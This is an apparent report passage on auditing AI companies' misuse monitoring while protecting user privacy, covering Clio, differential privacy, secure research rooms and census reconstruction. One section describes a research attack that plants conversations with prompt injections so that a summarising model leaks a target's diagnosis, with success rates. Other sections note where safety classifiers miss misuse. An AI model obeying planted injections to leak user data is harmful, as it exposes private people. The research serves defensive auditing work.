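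1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. The answer is a "facet", and the model's instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model converts each facet into a list of numbers, so that facets with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the facets into clusters.
3. The system discards every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
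4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to leave out private information.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

The system then groups the clusters into broader categories, so that someone can start with "writing assistance" and work down to narrower topics. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, the example company could process its 100 million monthly conversations for about $49,000.

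Anthropic tested an early version of Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics it knew in advance. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data. These results were encouraging, but the accuracy test covered topics, which are easier to recognise than misuse, and nobody tried to make the system leak during the privacy test. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio's free-text descriptions make a formal privacy guarantee difficult. Clio instead relies on several imperfect steps that are unlikely to all fail at once.

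Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse and has found several schemes that no single conversation would have revealed. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them.

Clio has also exposed weaknesses in the monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues asked a Claude model to score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players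 discussing how much damage their monsters could do.

This comparison is close to what an outside auditor would want, but Anthropic's staff run safety investigations on a less private version of Clio. That version keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. An outsider who received only the privacy-protected output would not see the small clusters, where unusual misuse is most likely to be.

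### The 2026 pilot for outside researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies with the system (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers chose the questions, Anthropic ran them, and only the descriptions and tallies left the company. None of the studies was an audit of safety monitoring. The Stanford group, for example, found that over half of conversations involved people handing Claude consequential tasks.

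Anthropic could review the work for accuracy and for anything that would compromise user privacy, help people break its rules or reveal its confidential information. Otherwise the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed it.

The pilot showed that summaries are hard to check when nobody can read the conversations behind them. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories without anyone noticing. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the Claude data. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that the wording had distorted them.

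In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns the researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small. It also tends to describe conversations in the worst light, and may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation can belong to only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to estimate how common something is.

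Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since the link revealed nothing about any identifiable person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

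The specialists worked under assumptions written by Anthropic. The imagined attacker was a competent outsider who had strong AI models and anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, but who worked only from the published results. Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations for the system to process, but judged this too impractical to be a serious risk.

### An attack with planted conversations

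Annamalai and colleagues studied that attacker. They ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and gave it 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and an invented medical conversation as the target. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 targets.

The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted conversations also contain prompt injections, which are instructions meant for the models that process the text, and these induce the summarising model to include the target's disease in its description. The minimum cluster size offers no protection, because it counts the attacker's conversations as if they came from other users. When the attacker declined to answer in doubtful cases, the results were:

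| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The widely quoted figure of 65% therefore comes from Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for. The success rate for Claude models is lower, but still serious for a system meant to reveal nothing about individuals. An attacker who always answered, guessing where necessary, was right for 34% of the targets, and for 39% when another language model searched the descriptions for clues.

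The attack becomes much harder as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it produced answers for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% (two people out of 100) among 100,000. Both answers at 100,000 conversations were correct, but the attacker could have guessed about half of such cases without the summaries.

The results for the automated privacy check are more troubling because they don't depend on dataset size in the same way. The researchers left the check out of their main experiments, then applied it to 163 descriptions from which the attack had correctly extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. The checking model's rationale was that the descriptions contained no names and that ages, genders and symptoms were too general to identify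 anyone. This did not account for the risk that indirect identifiers can identify someone when combined.

When the researchers reported the weakness, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter restrictions on access. In its appendix, Anthropic says it considers planting conversations impractical because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant them or what question the study was meant to answer. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past both automated and human review.

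Annamalai and colleagues replied that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial test did not consider an attacker who had that knowledge and wanted to expose a user. Annamalai and colleagues also pointed out that malicious users already send AI companies very large numbers of automated conversations. They argue that better filters will not be enough without a formal guarantee, and that a privacy audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

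Random sampling is the best part of Anthropic's defence. If the example company drew 250,000 conversations from its 100 million, each conversation would have a one in 400 chance of being selected. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to plant nearly 20,000. The attack would still fail 399 times out of 400 because the target's own conversation would not be in the sample.

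An audit of safety monitoring could remove that defence by summarising all 20,000 flagged conversations instead of a sample. An attacker could get planted conversations into that set by making them look like misuse. The 18,000 people whose conversations turned out not to be serious misuse would then have less protection than the users in Anthropic's pilot.

### Urania and the price of a guarantee

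Google's Urania produces summaries like Clio's, but with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the probability of any given result. The system adds random noise when it chooses the keywords that describe a cluster. A keyword may therefore appear even if nobody in the cluster mentioned it, so a reader can't be sure that it reflects a real conversation.

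Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With Claude models, the attacker answered correctly 48% of the time at the stronger of two privacy settings and 65% at the weaker one, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With Qwen models, every answer was correct at the weaker setting. Both settings were much weaker than those in normal use, so the experiment understates how well differential privacy can protect people.

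Stronger settings need more noise, which removes detail. Urania's developers found that even weak settings substantially reduced the quality of its summaries, which covered fewer of the topics in the data. Annamalai and colleagues note that the loss is often greatest for unusual cases and small groups. This may be acceptable in a study of how people use AI at work, but a safety auditor is looking for the unusual cases. Noise could hide a small group of people planning attacks, or add the name of a weapon to a cluster in which nobody had mentioned one.

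Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations. Someone who discussed an illness in 40 conversations would have weaker protection than someone who mentioned it once.

### Using summaries to check monitoring

Summaries are most useful for checking whom a monitor flags by mistake. If the example company clustered the 18,000 flagged conversations that its reviewers did not confirm, the auditor might learn that several thousand were about crime novels and several thousand about computer security, without reading any of them. The auditor could then compare those groups with the company's written definition of serious misuse. Common kinds of false alarm form large clusters, so minimum cluster sizes and modest noise do little to obscure them.

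Summaries are much weaker evidence about misuse that the monitor misses. A sample of 250,000 of the example company's unflagged conversations would contain, on average, about 0.6 of the 222 missed cases. Even if the company processed the whole month's conversations, the missed cases would form a cluster only if enough of them were alike. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

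Counting answers to a fixed question avoids the clustering problem. The company could have a model decide whether each conversation meets the agreed definition of serious misuse, and publish a table comparing the model's answers with the monitor's flags. OpenAI's system for studying how people use ChatGPT already works in a similar way. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, classifiers assign labels from fixed lists, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels also make it harder for an attacker to extract private text, although the researchers argue that planted conversations could still help someone get around the 100-user rule. But false alarms would again far outnumber the real cases. If the model wrongly marked one conversation in 1,000, there would be about 100,000 false alarms in the month.

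For all these summaries and tallies, the company selects the conversations, writes or approves the instructions, chooses the models and decides what to release. In Anthropic's pilot, the company's own Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what to share. The team removed or redacted clusters covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study and gave the researchers brief reasons. It shared most clusters about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding them is sensible in a public dataset, but an auditor of safety monitoring would need those clusters most. At the example company, 3% of the month's conversations would be 3 million, and those could include every case the monitoring missed.

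The pilot also left out business and API customers, as did the sample in the New York Times case. A company could publish an accurate summary of its consumer conversations while serious misuse went on through its API.

An auditor can check part of the process with test conversations. If the company agrees to summarise everything it flags, the auditor could send 200 similar conversations from enough different accounts to pass the minimum cluster size, and see whether a cluster of about the right size and description appears. If none does, the company would have to explain whether the monitor missed the conversations, its system lost them or someone removed them. If the cluster does appear, the auditor knows that conversations of this kind can get through the whole process. The test would not show whether the company had deleted real conversations from the log beforehand.

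## Secure research rooms for census and health records

Redaction and summaries protect users by changing the evidence before an auditor sees it. Census offices and health services often keep the records detailed and control the researchers instead. They decide who may use the records, where those people work and what they can take away. Researchers have worked under such rules for more than thirty years, so they have plenty of experience with the rules' drawbacks and failures.

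### The Five Safes

Many of these services describe their safeguards with a framework called the Five Safes. In *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, Green and Ritchie (2023) trace it to a 2003 proposal for a facility where academics could analyse confidential data held by the UK Office for National Statistics. The proposal covered projects, people, settings and outputs, and the office had added data by 2008. Each heading stands for a question, which an auditor of safety monitoring could ask too:

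| Heading | General question | In an audit of safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Does the question test a claim the company has made? |
| People | Will the users follow the rules? | What training do the auditors have, and what happens to one who leaks? |
| Settings | How well does the workplace protect the data? | Could an auditor copy a conversation and take it home? |
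| Data | Do the records hold more detail than the project needs? | Does the auditor need whole account histories or only single conversations? |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | Could a table in the audit report identify a user? |

A strong control under one heading can make up for a weak one under another. An office that publishes a dataset online can't control how people use it, so it must first remove almost everything that could identify anyone. If trained people use the same dataset in an isolated room and staff check all their results, the office may need to remove only names and other direct identifiers. Handling conversations this second way would preserve evidence of misuse that heavy redaction removes.

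The Five Safes framework doesn't specify how much control is enough. Green and Ritchie accept that organisations can treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and they call one UK government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. If an AI company made the same claim about its audit room, readers would still need to know what the controls were.

### One project in a US research data centre

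The US has 37 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, the first of which opened in Boston in 1994, according to *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025) by the New York City Independent Budget Office. An economist who wants to know what happens to people's pay after a factory closes can apply to use confidential records at one of these centres, because published tables don't follow individual workers.

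The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes the first stage. At least two subject experts review the proposal, and other staff check it for policy problems and disclosure risk and make sure the necessary data are available. The Bureau decides within 12 weeks, although other agencies that supplied the data may need longer. The economist must show that public data could not answer the question and that the work would benefit the Bureau's own programmes. The Bureau does not allow commercial, regulatory or enforcement uses.

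The economist then applies for "special sworn status", which requires fingerprints, a background check and an interview. The process takes at least three to four months. In *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the Census Bureau says that sworn researchers who reveal confidential information face the same penalties as its employees: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Their duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

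Researchers work in a secure room, at terminals with no hard drive, email or internet connection. The records stay on the Census Bureau's servers, and casual browsing of them is illegal. Researchers can't bring in laptops or USB drives, and if they need outside data, Bureau staff have to upload it. Handwritten notes stay in the room. Researchers may not discuss unreleased results outside it, even with a sworn colleague on the same project, and may not reveal that a particular firm appears in the data.

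Nothing leaves the room without disclosure control, the rules and checks that stop released results from revealing facts about individuals. The economist submits the results, a memo explaining them and the number of people or firms behind each figure. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the centre's administrator reviews the request first, then a disclosure officer approves it or refers it to a review board.

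The reviewers also look for facts that someone could work out by combining results. If the economist released the average pay of 500 workers and then of 497 of them, a reader could calculate the average for the other three. The Bureau keeps a cumulative record of each project's releases, so the economist can't avoid scrutiny by splitting a large request into small ones. It prefers estimates from statistical models to detailed tables and discourages the release of intermediate results. A typical release takes about six weeks, but researchers can use a faster route if they only want to report whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

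The economist must also leave behind the programs and enough documentation for someone else to reproduce the results. If auditors had to do the same, a second auditor could rerun the first one's analysis and find mistakes without taking any conversations out of the room.

### Secure research services in the UK

British services of this kind are usually called trusted research environments. One of the largest is the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics. According to DARE UK's *SOAR*, it can serve more than 5,000 accredited researchers and supports over 800 projects. As in the US, researchers work with individual records from which the office has removed direct identifiers. The main difference is that two people independently review every output, however simple, before its release.

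By contrast, at the SecureLab, another British service, the owners of each dataset approve the projects that use it, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. One organisation can therefore run the room while another decides which projects can use the data.

Output rules cover file formats as well as numbers. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service gives researchers access to health data, and its *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) requires graphs to be flat images. A graph copied from a spreadsheet can contain the whole table used to make it, which a checker who looked only at the picture would miss.

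### OpenSAFELY sends the code to the records

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English patients' medical records, does not let researchers view individual records. Its developers at the University of Oxford argue that removing names gives too little protection, because someone misusing a national database could find a celebrity's entire medical record by searching for details already in the news.

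Researchers using OpenSAFELY write their code on their own computers and test it on dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. When the code works, OpenSAFELY sends it to the data centre that already holds the patient records and runs it there automatically. Researchers can view the resulting tables, graphs and error logs in a secure area, but never the records themselves.

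Two trained checkers then examine anything the researcher wants to release. They can't see the raw records either. Each approves a file, asks for changes or rejects it, and both must approve it before it leaves.

OpenSAFELY publicly logs every run on real data, with the time, the person who requested it and what the code was meant to do. Researchers must publish their code when they share their results, and no later than 12 months after first running it on patient data. Someone reading the log could notice code that singled out 47-year-old bus drivers in one small town. The US centres also publish a list of projects, which the Census Bureau says is updated quarterly and includes details such as titles, researchers and datasets. A reader of that list couldn't tell what anyone had searched for.

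Several organisations share control. Two companies, TPP and Optum, supply record systems to family doctors and hold the data. NHS England decides which projects may go ahead, and the checkers come from several universities. The Profession Advisory Group, a committee representing doctors, gives advice. Its minutes (2026) show that it advised on a University of Nottingham application in August 2026, eight days after NHS England asked.

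By spring 2026, analysts from 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY for more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, their work helped show who was most at risk and how well vaccines worked. One project tracked vaccination across nearly 58 million records and found differences by ethnicity and deprivation, according to the University of Oxford. The platform at first allowed only research related to COVID-19, but opened to any health topic in 2026. Its coverage still depends on the companies that hold the records. As of January 2026, researchers couldn't use records held by Optum because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding.

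An AI company could run an auditor's code on its log in the same way. Counting flags or bans would be easy. Finding misuse in the text would be harder, because a disguised request to write malware has no standard term to search for, unlike the medical conditions that OpenSAFELY's researchers look up. The code would have to include a model that labels conversations, and the auditor could not read the ones it labelled wrongly. The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot had the same problem.

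### Validation servers

Dummy data help a researcher find programming errors but don't indicate what the real results will be. Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to imitate patterns in the real ones, such as the relationship between age and pay. A researcher can explore them, choose an analysis and send the code to a validation server, which reruns it on the real records and returns the results after disclosure control. The US Census Bureau has offered this service for a synthetic version of survey records linked to people's earnings and benefits.

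The economist could use such a service to develop most of the pay study without entering a research room. If pay fell by 12% in the synthetic data and 9% in the real data, the economist would report 9% and learn that the effect was too large in the synthetic data.

Synthetic data preserve only the patterns that their makers thought to include. Artificial conversations generated from an AI company's ordinary traffic might contain no serious misuse, and an auditor who explored them would then not discover what to ask about. Very faithful synthetic data may also reproduce details from real people's records. In an audit, synthetic conversations would be most useful for testing code, and they should not determine which questions the auditor may ask.

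### Delays, costs and checking errors

In the US, a project that needed the full 12-week review and then three to four months of security clearance would start about six to seven months after the application. The economist would then wait about six more weeks for each set of results. OpenSAFELY checks most outputs in less than seven days, and its *Review process for release requests* sets a target of five working days. Those times do not include NHS England's approval of the project.

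Staff and secure premises account for most of the cost. US centres charge access fees that vary by location, and a researcher who wants the Census Bureau to link an outside dataset to its records can expect to pay at least $25,000. In the UK, DARE UK's *SACRO* describes having two experts check results as a significant expense and a possible bottleneck. The Office for National Statistics ran a 14-month project, with £46,760 in funding, to try software that helps checkers spot risky results.

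The checkers' error rate is harder to establish. The UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* (2023) calls manual checking time-consuming and "prone to errors" but gives no error rate. A service could measure its own by planting tables with known problems among the requests, much as an auditor plants test conversations. If two checkers each independently missed 10% of unsafe tables, only 1% would get past both, but the second check would add little if they tended to overlook the same problems.

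Researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. By December 2025, the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting new proposals for data at the US centres, and data from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had become unavailable, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office. An AI company could likewise withdraw access from an auditor who had no firm right to it.

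### The UK Biobank breach

A recent failure happened at UK Biobank, a charity that collects health data from 500,000 volunteers. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told the charity that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The charity found three listings that appeared to offer such data.

A report by UK Biobank (2026) explains how the data got out. Since 2024, the charity had required nearly all researchers to work on its online platform, where they could not download the original files. They could still download their results, and nobody checked those for individual records. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered participants' data and then exported it. In two of the three cases, the person was not registered on the project and used a registered researcher's account.

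The data contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them through the listings. But its investigators relied heavily on explanations from the institutions involved and had little opportunity to verify them. UK Biobank banned those institutions and closed the platform. In June it said the platform would stay closed until it could check outputs, probably by hand at first. It planned to introduce an automated system in early 2027.

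The report describes the charity's access policies as aligned with the Five Safes. But some people broke the charity's written rule against exporting participants' data, and nobody inspected their exports. The charity learned of the breach from an outsider's email and only then began reviewing its archived activity logs.

Earlier leaks came from an even looser system, in which researchers had downloaded data to their own computers. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub between July and December 2025, asking it to remove data that researchers had posted. An auditor who took away a file of conversations could also post it accidentally. Having the auditor work in a supervised room would avoid that risk and make sharing logins much harder, although the auditor could still remember conversations.

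### The Christchurch Call pilots

Outsiders have also used remote methods to examine technology companies. In 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. They later backed tests of PySyft, software from OpenMined that lets outsiders run queries on a company's data without seeing it. The first tests ended in November 2023.

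Four outside researchers used PySyft to query logs of how people interacted with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video site. The UK's science and technology department describes the arrangement in its case study *OpenMined* (DSIT, undated). One researcher obtained descriptive statistics from both companies, which gave the others basic facts for designing their projects. PySyft added noise to the answers to provide differential privacy. The companies set the "privacy budget", a limit on how much all the answers together could reveal about any individual.

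*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study of whether Dailymotion's algorithm gave extra prominence to sexually suggestive videos. The researchers wrote their code using mock data from Dailymotion, then submitted it with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the code and allowed it to run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

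The pilots showed that a company can answer an outsider's question without handing over its users' records or going through a long legal review. But they involved only four researchers and two companies, and the DSIT case study warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. This is limited support for the case study's broader conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

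The companies could also refuse any question. Beers and Toner point this out and suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research they would otherwise decline. They add that future versions of the system could include ways to stop a company from deleting records before an audit. Dailymotion's result may well be right, but the pilot could not have shown whether the log was complete.

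### When the record holder is under examination

A statistics office has little stake in whether the economist finds that pay fell by 5% or 15%. An AI company has a great deal at stake when an auditor tests whether its recall is 90% or 20%. The existing systems give the record holder different amounts of power:

| System | Who approves the question | Does the outsider see individual records? | Who checks the results |
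|---|---|---|---|
| US research data centres | The Census Bureau and sometimes other data owners | Yes | Census Bureau staff |
| OpenSAFELY | NHS England | No | Two trained checkers |
| Dailymotion pilot | Dailymotion | No | PySyft, within a limit set by the company |

An AI company would have a conflict of interest in every audit of its own claims, whereas statistics offices have one only occasionally. The Census Bureau accepts only projects that benefit its programmes, and it tells researchers that nobody has a right to sworn status. Governments may also care what the figures show. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

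The company should therefore not be the only one to choose the extract, the part of the log that the auditor can use. It could list every conversation in the log under a random code and finalize the list before learning which month and codes the auditor has selected. A company that knew the selection earlier could run a stricter monitor over those old conversations and add the missing flags. OpenSAFELY has less need for this precaution because the holders of patient records don't improve them when they learn about a research project.

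An independent panel could decide which questions auditors may ask, as NHS England does for records that TPP and Optum hold. The company could advise the panel, since its staff know what each field in the log means and which code would crash the server, but it shouldn't have the final say. The panel would also protect users by refusing questions unrelated to the company's claims.

Output checks need the clearest limits, because privacy is an easy excuse for suppressing an embarrassing result. A checker should reject a table if it could identify a user, but not because it shows that the monitor has poor recall. The company could object to a release on specified grounds, such as a description that would help people evade the monitor, but someone independent should rule on the objection. The audit report could state how many results the checkers withheld and why, so that readers would know if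 the company had objected to most of them.

Copying the US rules too closely would cause a different problem, because they prohibit regulatory and enforcement uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* notes that courts can't admit people's census reports as evidence without their consent. These rules protect people who answer the census, and similar rules in an AI audit should protect users from having their conversations used against them. But they shouldn't prevent a regulator from using a finding that the company misstated its recall.

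The Census Bureau can also grant sworn status to people whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate it. They accept the same duty of confidentiality as researchers who use its data, but their reason for being there does not depend on the Bureau's opinion of their project.

### An audit of the example company

The example company could combine remote code with a small reading room. The remote code would run on the whole log. It could count how many conversations reached the model through each interface and how many of those the monitor had scored. If 3 million API conversations had no score, the auditor would find that gap in coverage without reading any of them. The code could also check whether the company had banned the accounts behind all 2,000 confirmed cases. If 60 of those accounts were still active, the company would have to explain why.

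Someone still has to read conversations to estimate precision and recall. With the samples from the earlier examples, the auditor in the room would read 400 flagged conversations and the 60 unflagged ones that a model had marked as misuse. At a minute each, they would take less than eight hours.

Of the roughly 460 conversations in the sample, about 50 would be serious misuse, including 10 cases that the monitor had missed. Outside auditors would also read about 410 conversations that were not serious misuse. This is a real loss of privacy, but a far smaller one than if they read all 18,000 flagged conversations that reviewers had not confirmed. The room's software should hide account names and log every conversation an auditor opens, so that a supervisor can ask the same day about any that is not in the sample.

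The auditor would also need a rule for emergencies. Someone who reads the 10 missed cases might find a plan for an attack, and a ban on using the data to make decisions about individuals would be indefensible in that case. The auditor could record a judgement on the case, lock it so that the audit result can't change, and then pass the conversation's code to the company's reviewers.

If the company deleted conversations after 90 days and took as long to clear auditors as the US centres do, the evidence would be gone months before anyone entered the room. Auditors should therefore have clearance before the audit begins, and the company should preserve the selected conversations as soon as it learns which were chosen. Because this keeps private text for longer than users may expect, the preservation should cover only the sample and end on a fixed date.

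An auditor can check whether the log is complete by planting test conversations. Suppose the auditor sends 200 through ordinary accounts and later runs code to look for them in the log. If the company had deleted 1% of all conversations at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 was missing. The test is much less likely to detect selective deletion. If the company knew about its 222 missed cases and deleted only those, it would remove about one conversation in 450,000, and all 200 test conversations would probably still be there.

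The company would also own the computers that run the auditor's code. With OpenSAFELY, it is reasonable to assume that the holders of patient records have no motive to alter the results, but an AI company might have one. It could run the code on an edited copy of the log and return results that look normal. The auditor might notice this in the reading room, because the conversations there should match the counts, but not if the company had made the two agree.

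## Releasing only statistics: thresholds, noise and their limits

An audit could also release only numbers, such as how many accounts the example company banned for fraud. Small or overlapping counts can still identify people, so secure research rooms have output checkers. The checkers apply fixed rules to counts, and differential privacy, a mathematical method, can replace some of their judgement.

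### Small counts in Medicare data

Medicare is the US health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Researchers who use its records may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figures from which a reader could work out such a count. ResDAC, the centre that helps researchers use the data, explains how this works in *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024).

In one of its examples, 2,690 patients had a certain procedure. Of these, 94 were aged 80 to 84 and 6 were 85 or older. The researcher can't publish the 6 but can merge the two groups and report 100 patients aged 80 or older. Statisticians call this coarsening, a term that also covers rounding.

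The researcher could instead replace the 6 with an asterisk, which is called suppression. A reader could still recover the 6 by subtracting the other age groups' counts from the total of 2,690, so the researcher must also hide a second count, such as the 94, even though it is harmless. After this secondary suppression, a reader can work out only that the two hidden counts add up to 100.

Percentages can also reveal small counts. If one table shows 200 white patients with diabetes and another shows that 4% of them had stage III cancer, a reader can calculate that 8 patients had that cancer stage. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, forbids medians, maximums and percentiles on its own research platform for groups of fewer than 50, since a maximum may be one patient's exact value.

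The Medicare rule allows zeros, so an auditor could report that none of the accounts behind confirmed cases was still active. But zeros can be revealing too. If a table showed that a school had 12 flagged accounts and no unflagged ones, readers would know that the monitor had flagged every account there.

A company could also use a minimum count to hide bad results. If an auditor found 60 missed cases, the company might propose sorting them into six types of 10 each, and all six counts would be withheld for falling below the minimum. The auditor should choose the categories before anyone sees the counts, and publish the total.

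### Subtracting one table from another

Suppose the example company follows the Medicare rule and releases two columns of figures about a rural district, in reply to two different questions:

| | All accounts | All accounts except veterinarians' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Confirmed as serious misuse | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Every released count is above 10, so both columns are allowed. But if the district has only one veterinarian, anyone who subtracts one column from the other learns that the company confirmed serious misuse on that person's account. This is called differencing.

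Rounding to the nearest 5 would help here, because 12 and 11 both become 10. It would fail if the true counts were 13 and 12, which become 15 and 10. A reader who knows there is only one veterinarian knows the true counts can differ by at most one, so any difference between the rounded figures reveals the answer.

A checker who keeps a record of past releases, as the Census Bureau does, would refuse to release the second column. But no checker can anticipate everything readers already know, and checking gets harder with each table released.

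### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses, some of which have only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between areas. It assumed that tables were safer than individual records. It released individual records for only a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

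Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by trying to turn the tables back into records. All of them worked for the Bureau or its contractors at the time. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together made up his census record. One showed that he was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

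For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation and had software search for a set of records that satisfied all of them. They used only 34 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly one set of records listing each person's sex, age band, race and ethnicity fitted the tables. An attacker could confirm that no other set fitted without seeing any confidential data.

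The rebuilt records had no names. An attacker would add them by matching the records by block, sex and age to a list of people, such as a marketing database, and so infer each person's race and ethnicity. With the commercial data of the time, the attack was right in 41% of matches. Someone who assumed that everybody had the most common race and ethnicity in their block would have been right in 46%. Critics who had said that guessing did about as well were correct on average.

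Guessing the most common answer rarely works for people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues identified about 3.4 million such people who were also the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and who lived in a block with only one possible solution. An attacker with accurate names, addresses and ages could match 2.4 million of them and would be right for 95% of those, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Users flagged by a monitor are also a small minority, so an average measure of privacy could easily overlook the harm to them.

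Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to the project's earlier results, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the tables and that the Bureau's claims were suspect unless it could prove its own reconstruction was unique. The later calculation proves this for the 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Some doubt remains for everyone else, although no alternative reconstruction could change more than about a fifth of all the records.

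### Differential privacy

Rules about small counts work only if whoever sets them foresees how a reader might combine results. Differential privacy, the guarantee behind Google's Urania, holds regardless of what else the reader knows.

Imagine two logs, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra account. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set S of possible answers:

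P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here P means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 1, no answer can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the account in the log as without it. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that someone's account was among the confirmed cases could be at most 73% sure after seeing the count. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

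Differential privacy still lets readers draw general conclusions. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white in the 2020 census. Anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence, but the guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. This is the Laplace mechanism. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one account can change the true answer:

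noise scale = sensitivity / ε

The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise, is the scale multiplied by √2. If the example company counts each account once, the sensitivity is 1. With an ε of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published figure is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the published figure is usually within 30 of the true count.

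Counting conversations rather than accounts would need far more noise. One account with 500 flagged conversations could change the count by 500, so the standard deviation of the noise at an ε of 1 would be about 700. Counting at most five conversations per account would reduce the standard deviation to about 7, but the total would then understate the activity of the heaviest abusers. Counting accounts is simpler, but it protects accounts rather than people, so someone with ten accounts would have only the protection of an ε of 10.

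### Protecting the example company's figures

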